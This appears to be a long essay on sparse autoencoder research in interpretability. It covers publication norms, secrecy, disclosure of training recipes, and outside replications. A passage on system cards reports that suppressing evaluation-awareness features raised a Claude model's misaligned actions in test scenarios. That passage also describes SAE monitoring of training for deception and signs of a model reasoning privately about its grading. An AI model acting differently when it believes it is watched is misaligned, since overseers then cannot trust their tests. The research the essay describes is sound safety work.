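Differences in vocabulary widen the gap. A critic on the Alignment Forum pointed out in 2023 that deep-learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012, while the safety community wrote about "superposition" and mostly did not cite that work. Someone who searches for one word will miss papers that use only the other. The critic granted that later safety articles discussed the earlier work much more thoroughly. A reader replied that approaching an old problem afresh can be valuable.

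The academic in the LessWrong debate urged safety researchers to write proper papers, and recalled that some had replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But some people they have never met may have exactly the expertise they need. Others admitted that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper. They won't learn if they never try, and early-career researchers without papers find it harder to get academics to take them seriously.

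The history of SAEs only partly supports this argument. Anthropic's 2023 article was a web page, yet Saphra and Wiegreffe count it as the start of a flurry of research, citing eleven follow-ups from 2024, most of them from outside Anthropic. A famous lab evidently doesn't need a conference to find readers, though an unknown author might. Moving to conferences didn't reunite the two communities either, because mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly chose general machine-learning venues over NLP ones. The NLP conferences' restrictions on preprints, since lifted, were part of the reason. Many popular guides to mechanistic interpretability also start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, leaving out older papers. Those papers were public all along, so better methods sections would not have fixed the omission.

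### Weak evidence

A researcher who looks at the texts that activate a feature and names it "legal language" has a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher could predict which new texts will activate the feature, or what the model will do without that feature. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say that their own field has commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. They attribute this to the time and mental effort that testing takes.

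Critics think informal publishing makes this worse, because nobody can insist on the missing test. In early May 2024, one of them published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, he judged that it had done three of the ten things he listed. It had shown that SAEs could be used for a worthwhile kind of task, but not that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour as effectively as other methods. He also complained that it left out earlier work on convincing but false interpretations, an omission that peer reviewers would normally have pointed out.

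A reader replied that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, while only a company like Anthropic could find out whether SAEs work on a model that large. This division of work seems sensible, but it depends on outsiders being able to train comparable SAEs, which requires the training recipe.

Peer review also lets weak evidence through. The same critic had earlier looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. There were four, and he thought none had tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. This is only one person's judgment of four papers, but all four had passed review. The field had this weakness before anyone published SAEs informally. Two years before Conjecture's post, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that reliance on intuition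 had produced illusory progress.

Loose methods can also produce useful results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits ad hoc analysis with improvements to neural networks, for example through the study of unusually large values in attention mechanisms. Researchers could still work this way if they wrote full methods sections, and readers would learn how many features the researchers had looked at before choosing their examples, which is the first thing to ask about an impressive example.

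### What completeness would cost

Writing takes time away from research, as Olah and Carter accept, but a team should be able to list its training settings in hours, because it needed them to run the training. A really good explanation is more work, and Olah and Carter say it can take as much effort as the original discovery. In their experience, most good researchers who explain their work badly aren't hiding anything, but don't find it worthwhile to divert energy from getting results. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, thinks the production of explanations has since failed to keep up with the production of research. The objection about time has more force against ablation studies, which need many extra runs.

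Defenders of informal notes also argue that a recipe changes soon after a formal paper is published. Anthropic's did change quickly. The April 2024 recipe appeared six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and nine months later Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published another, with four times the default learning rate and at least eight times the batch size. A paper that spent a year in review could have been two recipes behind. But an outdated recipe still matters to anyone who wants to check the features it produced, and good recipes can stay useful for longer than these defenders suggest. In *Training SAEs*, a guide last updated in November 2025, Stevens still recommends Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) as the best references. Both were first released in 2024. The OpenAI work is a conference paper with public code and a section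 on its training recipe.

The most serious objection is that the full write-up might never appear. If Anthropic had insisted on ablating every decision first, it might never have published the April 2024 note, which is the fullest account of how the SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were trained. *Research Debt* gives this objection some support, observing that researchers often have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because traditional venues won't take the developed version. Olah and Carter also think it is natural for young ideas to carry some research debt, and object only when authors put an idea in a paper and then abandon it.

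This makes the demand for full methods much more reasonable for a flagship article, on which dozens of people will build, than for a note about a failed experiment. The OpenAI paper suggests that a company can meet that demand when it wants to. In 2017, Olah and Carter mentioned that some researchers explain their work badly to keep competitors from catching up, but they thought this was rarely the main motive.

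## The case that secrecy and competition matter more than format

Olah and Carter played down competition in 2017, but both were later co-authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), which gives it as a reason for leaving things out. Templeton and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they studied, "a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons". They say this is why, for example, they did not report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

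If secrecy matters more than format, a company that sells access to a model should withhold the same facts from a web article, a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper. The Sonnet paper fits this prediction so far, since Templeton and colleagues kept the statement unchanged when they posted a preprint in 2026.

### What the omissions hide

An SAE's input and output must have the same dimension as the activations it reconstructs, so a reader who doesn't know the size of the model can't work out how much compute a run took. Templeton and colleagues explain that compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, if the activation dimension and the other settings stay fixed. Readers can therefore tell that a training step for the SAE with 34 million features took about eight times as much compute as one for the SAE with 4 million, but they can't work out the amount for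 either.

The missing quantity is the width $D$. An SAE with $F$ features has about $DF$ weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, and computing the updates takes roughly twice as many operations as that, so the total is about $12DF$ operations per token. The table applies this estimate to the largest Sonnet SAE at two widths, chosen only for illustration.

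| | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the SAE | 275 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Operations per training token | 1.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Features per dimension | 8,192 | 2,048 |

Collecting the activations also takes compute, because Sonnet has to process every token up to its middle layer. Estimating how much requires knowing how many parameters Sonnet has.

Anyone who wants to copy Anthropic's proportions on a smaller model needs to know the ratio of features to dimensions. The largest SAE in the 2023 study had 256 features per neuron. The smallest Sonnet SAE would have the same ratio if Sonnet's width were 4,096, but only 64 features per dimension if it were 16,384.

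The width also changes the effect of the sparsity penalty. Anthropic scaled the activations so that their average squared length equaled the width, $D$, and used a penalty strength of 5. If an activation consists of 100 equally strong, perpendicular features, each has a true value of $\sqrt{D/100}$, which is 6.4 at a width of 4,096 and 12.8 at 16,384. The penalty lowers each value by 2.5, or 39% at the smaller width and 20% at the larger one. A reader who uses a penalty strength of 5 on another model can't tell how similar the effect will be.

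Missing units can leave readers able to use only part of a published result. Templeton and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell roughly as $aC^{-b}$, a power law in the compute budget $C$. If a plot of such a law has numbers on its axis but no unit for $C$, readers can recover $b$ but not $a$. They can work out how much to lower the learning rate when their budget grows tenfold, but not which learning rate to start from.

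The simplified tokenizer probably matters least. Because of it, readers can't be sure that the token boundaries in highlighted text are the ones Sonnet uses, which is a problem for features that fire on fragments of words. It also makes the shares of dead features harder to compare, because the amount of text in Anthropic's sample of ten million tokens depends on the tokenizer.

All of this makes Anthropic's results harder to check, but it doesn't stop anyone from training an SAE on a different model. Even with every omitted fact, an outsider couldn't repeat the work on Sonnet without its weights. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that interpretability research on large models requires more access than paying customers get, and that a lab has to develop such models internally.

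### The same team with a research model

The 2023 study is a useful comparison because much of the same team published it on the same website. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, so outsiders could train a similar model on the same data. They also reported the width of the layer, the sizes of their SAEs and the 8 billion activations they used for training. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the training compute for the Sonnet SAEs, but these figures are enough to estimate it for the largest SAE in the 2023 study: $12 \times 512 \times 131{,}072 \times 8$ billion, or about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, if each activation was used once.

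The format stayed the same while disclosure changed, as the secrecy argument predicts. The two models differed in more than commercial value, since a one-layer model is also much smaller and easier to describe. But Anthropic's own explanation establishes that competition was the reason it withheld the facts it named.

The argument about secrecy and competition doesn't settle much about the training recipe, most of which Anthropic published. Selling Sonnet seems to have limited what Anthropic disclosed about the model more than what it disclosed about its SAEs.

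### Anthropic's publication policy

This division follows a policy that Anthropic set out in March 2023, which sorts its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. "Alignment capabilities" covers training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers work to establish whether models really are aligned, including mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic states no similar reluctance to publish research in the last two areas.

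When an SAE is trained on a commercial model, the SAE is alignment science, but the size of the model comes from capabilities work. The Sonnet paper omits about what one would expect under the policy, and it refers readers to the policy for more on safety and publication.

Safety research and commercial research overlap, so work labeled as safety research may still be useful to a competitor. For example, Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, as safety research. It acknowledges that the method also makes money and that others in AI safety dispute the label.

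The policy also gives only a safety reason for holding research back, whereas the Sonnet paper adds a competitive one. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, notes on the policy, complains that the policy never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders, employees or the company itself, all of which would push towards faster development. A company worried about dangerous AI and a company worried about its rivals would both keep quiet about the size of their model, so outsiders can't use that silence to tell which worry is behind it.

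### Can interpretability research be dangerous to publish?

If understanding models also helps people build stronger ones, a cautious lab might withhold its SAE research as well as facts about the model. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, discuss this worry and collect opinions from other AI safety researchers. They see no general answer, but recommend sharing work that could advance capabilities with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

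They argue for caution because people can usually improve a system more easily once they understand it. They concede that interpretability had so far contributed to very few advances in capabilities, and that most advances came from high-level insights and trial and error. But this is only mildly reassuring, because interpretability had not done much for safety either. If its usefulness for both grows together, publishing will become risky at about the time the research starts to work. They also warn that a few publication decisions will probably account for most of the harm or benefit, so an author can infer little about the safety of a major publication from five harmless ones.

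A paper on H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a new language-model architecture that drew on interpretability research, prompted the discussion. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as evidence that the concern is real and argues that most good interpretability research should not be published, but concedes that H3 itself would probably not speed up AI much. A commenter on the case study who had discussed the H3 paper with Hobbhahn thought it should change few minds because similar papers already existed. The improvements that *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits to work on attention mechanisms might be a stronger example.

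Of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked, Nate Soares came closest to wanting secrecy. His ideal was a large interpretability community that shares findings freely among its members, keeps them from everyone else and promises not to use them to build stronger models. Another contributor thought proper alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who could do this could probably improve models enormously. That contributor wanted researchers to start setting up confidentiality agreements early.

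Nanda disagreed. He thought the field was not yet good at interpretability and needed many more people, including academics. He also thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse it. He would ask whether a result directly helps someone build stronger models without adding to understanding, but he thought such work was mostly not worth doing anyway. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, which would make publication safer.

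A commenter quoted an argument that secrecy may do little harm if interpretability advances through a single great insight, but does a lot if it advances through tools, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. SAE training looks much more like tool development, since most of its progress has come from small changes to penalties, schedules and the treatment of dead features.

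Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that a sparse coding scheme was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers, the standard design for language models. This seems right, at least for details like a resampling schedule, which would hardly help anyone build a better model. Concern about capabilities could justify withholding a striking discovery about how Sonnet works, but it gives almost no reason to withhold the settings of the SAE that found it. In practice, Anthropic published the discoveries.

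### Close releases and competing labs

Several groups released SAE results within weeks of one another, which can look like a race. In 2023, the Cunningham preprint and Anthropic's article appeared about a month apart. In 2024, Google DeepMind released gated SAEs in April, Anthropic published the Sonnet paper on 21 May, and OpenAI released its work on GPT-4 in June.

The dates are public, but there is no comparable record of the motives. Bricken and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the close timing in 2023, describing the work that led to the Cunningham preprint as an independent response to Anthropic's earlier article on superposition. Two groups that start from the same article and the same open problem may well finish at about the same time. The Cunningham team also had no commercial model to protect, and by May 2024 Cunningham was a co-author of the Sonnet paper.

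A race is more plausible for 2024, since all three companies sold language models. But competition over products and competition for scientific credit can have opposite effects on disclosure. A company that wants others to adopt its method has a reason to explain it well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both described their SAE training in some detail, so if rivalry made labs hide their settings, it did not do so consistently.

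In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, two people outside Anthropic guessed at the pressures inside it. One suspected that the interpretability team was under substantial pressure to help with capabilities, because people want to impress their colleagues. The other thought the team probably chose its research almost entirely on its own, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture. Neither offered internal documents or testimony. The firmest evidence about competition is the sentence in the Sonnet paper, which concerns the model.

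### SAEs in system cards

More recently, SAEs have become a tool for testing commercial models before release. Anthropic reports these tests in system cards, long documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. These cards give much less detail about SAE training than the Sonnet paper did, although their conclusions can matter more.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot from late in the model's training. It reports that reconstruction error and sparsity "remained stable" when Anthropic applied the SAE to other snapshots, but gives no figures for either. It also doesn't state the number of features, though one of them is numbered 1,016,802. If the numbering is consecutive, the SAE had at least a million.

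Anthropic used this SAE to study whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. On 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model took no misaligned actions. The researchers then suppressed features for concepts such as fake or fictional content, along with related directions found without the SAE. Suppressing some of these raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing random features left it at zero. The random features are a good control because they show that not just any disturbance causes the effect. But readers have only selected examples for judging how cleanly the SAE separates "fictional" from neighbouring concepts.

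Anthropic also listed SAE features among its practical tools in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using them to monitor training. It picked features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged transcripts where one fired unusually strongly. The card places the SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, but its description of the method omits the SAE's size, training data and loss.

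Another tool suggested that the model was privately reasoning about how it would be graded, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspected that its SAEs might be too small to have learned one. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing how large the SAEs were.

Secrecy could explain why the cards don't reveal the models' widths. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Secrecy explains the missing SAE figures less well, because Anthropic published the same kinds of figures for Sonnet in 2024 without revealing that model's width. The cards probably omit them because they are about the safety of the model, and the SAE is one instrument among several.

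Anthropic has since turned to natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company says that SAEs taught it a great deal but that their outputs "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic used the newer method to examine the model's internal states in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card refers readers to a separate paper for the method.

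### Which gaps secrecy explains

When a fact about SAE training is missing from the record, two questions help separate secrecy from haste and poor documentation as the cause. Would the fact tell a rival something about a commercial model? Do researchers with no such model to protect also leave it out? The table applies these questions to gaps in the record.

| Missing or unclear information | Does secrecy explain it? |
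|---|---|
| Sonnet's size, tokenizer and some plot units | Yes, by Anthropic's own account |
| Figures for choosing the number of training steps, January 2025 | Possibly, if they would reveal the scale of work on commercial models |
| Size and error of the SAEs in system cards | Only weakly, since Anthropic disclosed such figures in 2024 |
| Learning-rate warm-up, absent from the 2023 article | No, the study used a research model and public data |
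| Ablation studies of the 2024 and 2025 recipes | No, Anthropic said it had not tested every choice |
| Two different penalty strengths in the January 2025 recipe | No, both numbers are public |
| When to subtract the average activation | No, researchers were also inconsistent about it on public models |

When a company keeps training details secret, the omissions mostly prevent people from checking claims about a particular commercial model. A better methods section would not supply those details unless the company decided to reveal more. Newcomers' complaints are closer to the omissions that secrecy doesn't explain, because those affect people training SAEs on models that anyone can download.

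Conjecture's missing code from 2022 is harder to attribute to either fast publishing or secrecy. The researchers left it out to save time, but it was also proprietary, so they might not have been free to share it even if they had taken another week to tidy it up.

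## How much of the 2023 recipe was disclosed

Whether haste or secrecy caused the gaps in the SAE record matters only if the gaps were serious. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) is a good place to check, because several outside groups took their recipe from it. Bricken and colleagues chose public training text partly to make the experiments more reproducible, and they added an appendix of advice for people training their own SAEs.

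### An item-by-item audit

In the table, an item counts as partly stated if readers have to infer some of it or choose between two possible meanings.

| Part of the recipe | Stated | Partly stated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer; 100 billion tokens of the Pile; widths of 128 and 512; Adam | Tokenizer, by type only | Learning rate; batch size; trained weights |
| Data | 40 million contexts (passages of text), 250 tokens from each; 10 billion activation vectors, shuffled; no repeats | — | — |
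| Size and length of run | 512 to 131,072 features; 8,192 vectors per step; 1 million steps | — | — |
| Starting values | PyTorch's default random weights (Kaiming Uniform); tied biases at the geometric median | — | — |
| Loss | Squared error plus an L1 penalty | Sum or mean of the squared errors; penalty strength | — |
| Optimiser | Adam; decoder directions of length one | How to keep them at length one; effect of the learning rate | Learning rate itself; Adam's own settings; weight decay; gradient clipping |
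| Schedules | — | Learning rate, probably constant | Warm-up |
| Dead features | Six-step resampling procedure, with its timing | — | — |
| Evidence | Rough order of importance | Reasons and anecdotes for each choice | Ablation results |
| Code | — | An outsider's training code | Anthropic's own |

Bricken and colleagues report enough numbers for readers to check them against one another. Drawing 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts gives 10 billion activation vectors. A million training steps of 8,192 vectors use 8.19 billion of them, so no vector has to be used twice. They also explain why they sampled this way. Repeated data gave worse results, and both repetition and taking too many tokens from one context seemed to produce more dead features.

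"Tied biases" means that these SAEs subtract an offset before encoding and add the same offset back after decoding. The offset starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. Unlike the mean, the geometric median can't be moved far by a few extreme vectors. On toy problems, the SAE had failed to give the expected results without an offset in both places.

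Anthropic disclosed enough for an outsider to work out how its method differed from a rival one. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the Cunningham team compared the two without asking Anthropic for comments. Anthropic had used separate weights for the encoder and decoder, a second offset, resampling and 800 times as much training data. The team member had to estimate the size of Anthropic's language model, at about 13 million parameters, but this gap was harmless. Assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all of those parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The remaining 200,000 or so can be calculated from the two widths in Anthropic's article.

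Bricken and colleagues also reported results that anyone following the recipe can compare with their own. In the SAE they mostly studied, which had 4,096 features, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and were odd in other ways. Loss recovered was 79%. A newcomer who copies this setup and finds half the features dead knows that something has gone wrong, but can't tell the cause from these figures.

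### Resampling in six steps

The appendix is at its most detailed on resampling:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps of training, find every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random 819,200 inputs, the equivalent of a hundred batches.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An input with a loss of 3 is then nine times as likely to come up as one with a loss of 1.
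4. For each dead feature, draw one input by these odds, scale it to length one and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among live features, and set its encoder offset to zero.
6. For every weight and offset changed, reset Adam's running averages of past gradients.

Step 5 gives each revived feature encoder weights one-fifth as long as the average for live features, so it fires weakly at first. Suppose the average length is 1. On an input of length 10 in exactly its direction, a revived feature fires at 2, while a typical live feature pointing the same way would fire at 10. Bricken and colleagues call this resetting crucial, because a feature that came back at full strength would disrupt the rest of the SAE.

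The 2023 paper also reports that resampling still caused sudden spikes in the loss, and that doing it too often made training diverge. It says the procedure beat both no resampling and giving dead features fresh random weights, but gives no figures for either comparison. It also doesn't explain why resampling stops a tenth of the way through the run.

A programmer could turn the six steps into code almost line by line. The only ambiguity is whether the "input" in steps 4 and 5 is the raw activation or the activation after the SAE has subtracted its offset. Early readers seem to have found the procedure more complicated than unclear. Nanda, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, called it a "complex scheme" and used fresh random weights instead. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*,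 called it "wacky" but adopted it.

### Missing and ambiguous settings

The strangest gap is the final learning rate, which Bricken and colleagues never give. They do describe trying several rates with different numbers of training steps. Lower rates, given enough steps, led to a lower loss and more features that looked real. Reducing the rate during a run didn't help further.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* gives the missing value as 0.001 but cites no source. That may well be right, but the post isn't a reliable substitute for the article, because it reports that Anthropic trained on 20 billion tokens, whereas the article gives just over 8 billion activation vectors. Somebody most likely forgot to include the number, since printing it would have taken almost no time and the research model had no commercial secrets to protect.

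Learning-rate warm-up is harder to judge, because a reader can't tell whether Anthropic trained without it or left it out of the write-up. It matters because Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small the weight's gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and on the first step both come from a single gradient, so the ratio is 1 or −1. Before the averages settle, a few such steps can stop a feature from activating on any input. Marks and Mueller added a brief warm-up to solve this problem.

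The appendix also omits weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient) and Adam's own settings. Most readers would probably leave these at the software's defaults, and Anthropic may have done the same. They are easy to write down, and Anthropic's April 2024 recipe covers them all, along with a learning rate, in one paragraph.

Readers have to infer the strength of the main SAE's L1 penalty from the text. It gives 0.004 for the SAE with 131,072 features and describes the first six runs, which include both SAEs, as having a fixed penalty and increasing sizes. This implies that the main SAE also used 0.004. The text also links to a table of all the runs.

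The printed loss formula is misleading, so knowing the penalty strength is not enough to reproduce the training. The formula sums the squared errors over all 512 neurons, but according to a note underneath, the reconstruction error is their mean. Using the mean makes the penalty 512 times stronger relative to the reconstruction error. For example, suppose that only one feature is active, its true value is 6, and the penalty strength is 0.004. The best value for the feature is then 5.998 with the sum and 4.98 with the mean.

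At least one careful reader seems to have missed the note. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* lists averaging the squared errors as a departure from Anthropic's settings, which its author guessed would "scale better", but Anthropic had also averaged them.

The instructions for keeping decoder directions at length one are also easy to misread. At first, Anthropic reset every direction to length one after each update. This cancels any part of the update that changed the direction's length, but Adam has already used that part to compute its step sizes. Bricken and colleagues write that "instead removing" this part of the gradient before the update gave a small but real reduction in the loss. The lengths still drift unless something corrects them, because by the Pythagorean theorem a step at right angles to a direction makes it slightly longer. The word "instead", however,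 suggests that the reset is no longer needed. Nanda removed this part of the gradient without doing the reset, and later listed the omission as a bug.

The article does not include Anthropic's training code, which would have settled all these points, from the learning rate to the meaning of "input" in the resampling procedure. The only training code it mentions is Nanda's own, which he describes in his comment beneath the article as "(very!) rough".

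### Why there was no ablation study

The appendix covers five departures from a standard autoencoder or its usual training, in rough order of importance: tied biases, separate encoder and decoder weights, resampling, the choice of learning rate, and the treatment of the decoder gradient. Bricken and colleagues write that both theory and "empirical ablations" support their changes. But they chose to offer "intuition and anecdotal evidence" rather than rigorous ablation experiments, because the changes came at different periods of the research and can interact.

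The anecdotes vary in quality. The evidence for separate encoder and decoder weights comes from three features for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) in trained SAEs. Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder weights point further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish them. This shows that the SAE makes use of having separate weights, but not that its features are more interpretable as a result. For the learning rate and the decoder gradient, readers learn whether the loss rose or fell, but not by how much.

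The first half of Anthropic's explanation is convincing. It couldn't simply collect its old results in a table, because a comparison made before the team invented resampling is little guide to the final recipe. The second half weakens its case. If the changes interact, a proper study is more valuable, because readers can't work out what each change contributes by adding up separate anecdotes.

A lack of compute probably didn't prevent Anthropic from testing the five changes individually. Training the full recipe and five versions that each undo one change, with three random seeds each, takes 18 runs. The largest SAE in the article has 32 times as many features as the main one, so training it took roughly 32 times as much compute. All 18 runs at the main SAE's size would therefore have used little more than half the compute of the largest SAE. Anthropic also published features from 90 trained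 dictionaries.

A better reason for caution, though the authors don't give it in this context, is that they had no measure of success they fully trusted. An ablation study scored by loss could have shown which ingredients lower the loss but little about which ones produce interpretable features. To learn that, people would have had to inspect features from every run, and in the article's own evaluation a single author had scored only 162 features and neurons by hand.

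Some record of earlier comparisons existed. In the author contributions statement, the other authors write that it is hard to communicate "just how much work" Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into algorithms and hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. They also credit Templeton with software that automatically plotted comparisons between experiments, and they name seven people who tried SAEs and older dictionary learning methods on toy problems and small image models.

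Critics of informal publishing can cite the acknowledgement as plain evidence that the tuning was laborious, but it was written to credit two colleagues and gives no count of runs or hours. Some of the work also went into inventing methods that newcomers could copy, such as resampling, so we can't tell from it how much tuning was left for others to repeat. The plots are more relevant, because Anthropic could have released some of them as they were, with a warning that they came from different versions of the recipe.

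### What a finished recipe leaves out

Bricken and colleagues mostly leave out the search that led to their recipe, though they are open about ideas that failed. They spent a long time trying to train language models whose neurons would be interpretable from the start, and they explain with a worked example why they gave up. They also tried to judge SAEs by the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data. They dropped this measure because an SAE with hundreds of features active on each token could score better than a sparser one.

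"Towards Monosemanticity" is less specific about settings that failed than about those that worked. The appendix lists several causes of dead features, including a learning rate that is too high, a batch size that is too low and too many training steps, but gives no values for these limits. Some of the advice also conflicts. Lower learning rates need more steps to be useful, but more steps produce more dead features, although some of these are rare features that were useless before they died. A newcomer who can't train for Anthropic's million steps has to find a new balance, and a list of settings that failed would narrow the search.

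Readers also can't reconstruct the order in which the team made its discoveries, so they can't tell which parts of the finished recipe were essential. For example, Anthropic may have introduced resampling while its learning rate was still too high, to fix a problem that the lower rate later reduced. The article neither confirms this nor rules it out, and Anthropic had stopped using resampling by April 2024.

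The hardest part of the recipe to write down is how Bricken and colleagues judged their runs. One of their main guides was a histogram of feature densities on a logarithmic scale, where a feature's density is the share of tokens on which it fires. They looked at how many features an SAE had found and how rare the rarest were, and they say that "anecdotally" these two numbers were a decent guide to quality.

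Many of the histograms have two humps. In one run the team discusses, the right-hand hump is at about one token in 100,000, and almost all the features in it were interpretable. The left-hand hump, at about one in ten million, is the cluster of rare, mostly meaningless features. The humps were often completely separate in small early experiments. They often overlapped in runs with many features and a strong penalty, so the team also had to use each feature's offset and how closely its encoder and decoder weights matched to tell the two groups apart.

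Reading these plots takes practice. A feature that fires on one token in ten million has only about a 10% chance of firing in a sample of a million tokens. A newcomer with a sample of that size would count most of the features in the left-hand hump as dead and might never learn that the hump was there. There is also no rule for choosing between a setting that finds more features and one that finds rarer ones. The authors suspected that the right-hand hump might be two, and admitted that there was much about these distributions they still didn't understand.

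The 2023 paper includes histograms for every run on its main language model, which readers can compare with their own. But these runs differ only in the number of features and the strength of the penalty, so readers never see what the histogram looks like when the learning rate is wrong, which is what someone with a failing run most needs to recognise.

The appendix to the 2023 article covers the recipe well, apart from the learning rate and a few other optimiser settings, and parts of it are detailed enough to program from. Newcomers can fairly complain about the missing ablation results, code and history of the search for the recipe, but not that the article lacked a methods section.

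## What the first outside groups had to work out again

Outside researchers published at least four accounts of training SAEs with Anthropic's 2023 recipe, or something close to it, within four months of the article. Neel Nanda published the first, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. In December 2023, Marks and Mueller released SAEs for a six-layer model, and Arthur Conmy ranked the parts of the recipe in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* followed in February 2024. Some of this work repeated what Anthropic had already done, some adapted the recipe to other models, which Anthropic could not have done for them, and some produced new results.

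| | Language model | Features per SAE | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, main SAE | Their own, one layer | 4,096 | 8.2 billion |
| Nanda | GELU-1L, one layer | 16,384 | 2 billion |
| Marks and Mueller | Pythia-70m, six layers | 8,192 or 32,768 | About 800 million |
| Conmy | GELU-1L, one layer | About 65,000 or 131,000 | Mostly about 245 million |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | About 25,000 | 300 million |

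Each outside group trained on less than a quarter as much data as Anthropic. A typical run of Conmy's had 60,000 steps of 4,096 activation vectors each, or 245.8 million vectors in all, about 3% of Anthropic's 8.19 billion (which Conmy mistakenly gives as 20 billion). The outside groups were therefore testing a recipe for long runs on short ones, which probably caused some of their trouble.

### Steps that Anthropic had published

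Nanda's replication supported the article's main claim. Six of the first eight features he examined outside a cluster of rarely firing ones seemed interpretable. But that cluster contained about 60% of his features, whereas in Anthropic's main SAE, 4% of features were dead and another 7% fired extremely rarely. Nanda thought the difference might be because he took "the lazy route" and reset features with random weights, which Anthropic had found worse than its own procedure.

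The skipped step is a likely cause, but the two percentages exaggerate the gap. Nanda counted every feature that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas Bricken and colleagues used a cut-off of one in a million. By the end of his run, most of his cluster fired on between one token in 32,000 and one in 10,000, so Anthropic's cut-off would have missed most of it. But the cluster was real. It formed a separate hump in his histogram, and removing its features reduced loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

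Nanda's resets also stopped working partway through training. Every 120 million tokens, his code reset any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare features began to fire more often and rose above that threshold, so the code no longer reset them. A follow-up comment on his post describes a run on a two-layer model with the same settings, which produced dead features but few extremely rare ones. That run used a different set of activations, so it isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that random resets don't always lead to a cluster of extremely rare features.

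In February 2024, Anthropic wrote that most features in its own very wide SAEs had ended up in the same kind of cluster, despite careful resampling. Nanda had compared his SAE with one a quarter of its size, though both had eight features per neuron. If he had compared it with one of Anthropic's wider runs, the 60% figure might not have looked so strange.

Marks and Mueller copied the resampling procedure but changed its timing. Anthropic's last reset left the revived features 900,000 steps to settle. Marks and Mueller reset features every 30,000 steps, and their last reset, at step 90,000 of 100,000, left only 10,000. In the later layers, their narrower SAEs had a spike of features that fired very often. They suspected, "with very low confidence", that the late reset caused this, because revived features tend to fire on a great many inputs at first and 10,000 steps may be too few to correct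 that. Anthropic had published the timing without explaining it, so readers could not tell that it might matter.

Bloom's group was busy with many other ideas about what to fix and overlooked a step near the top of Anthropic's list of changes, starting the decoder's offset at the geometric median. Bloom reports that "we simply hadn't implemented it" until shortly before the February release. Adding the step seemed to make a big difference by helping to prevent features that fired all the time, which had made earlier SAEs look better than they were. Bloom also noticed informally that the plain mean might have worked just as well.

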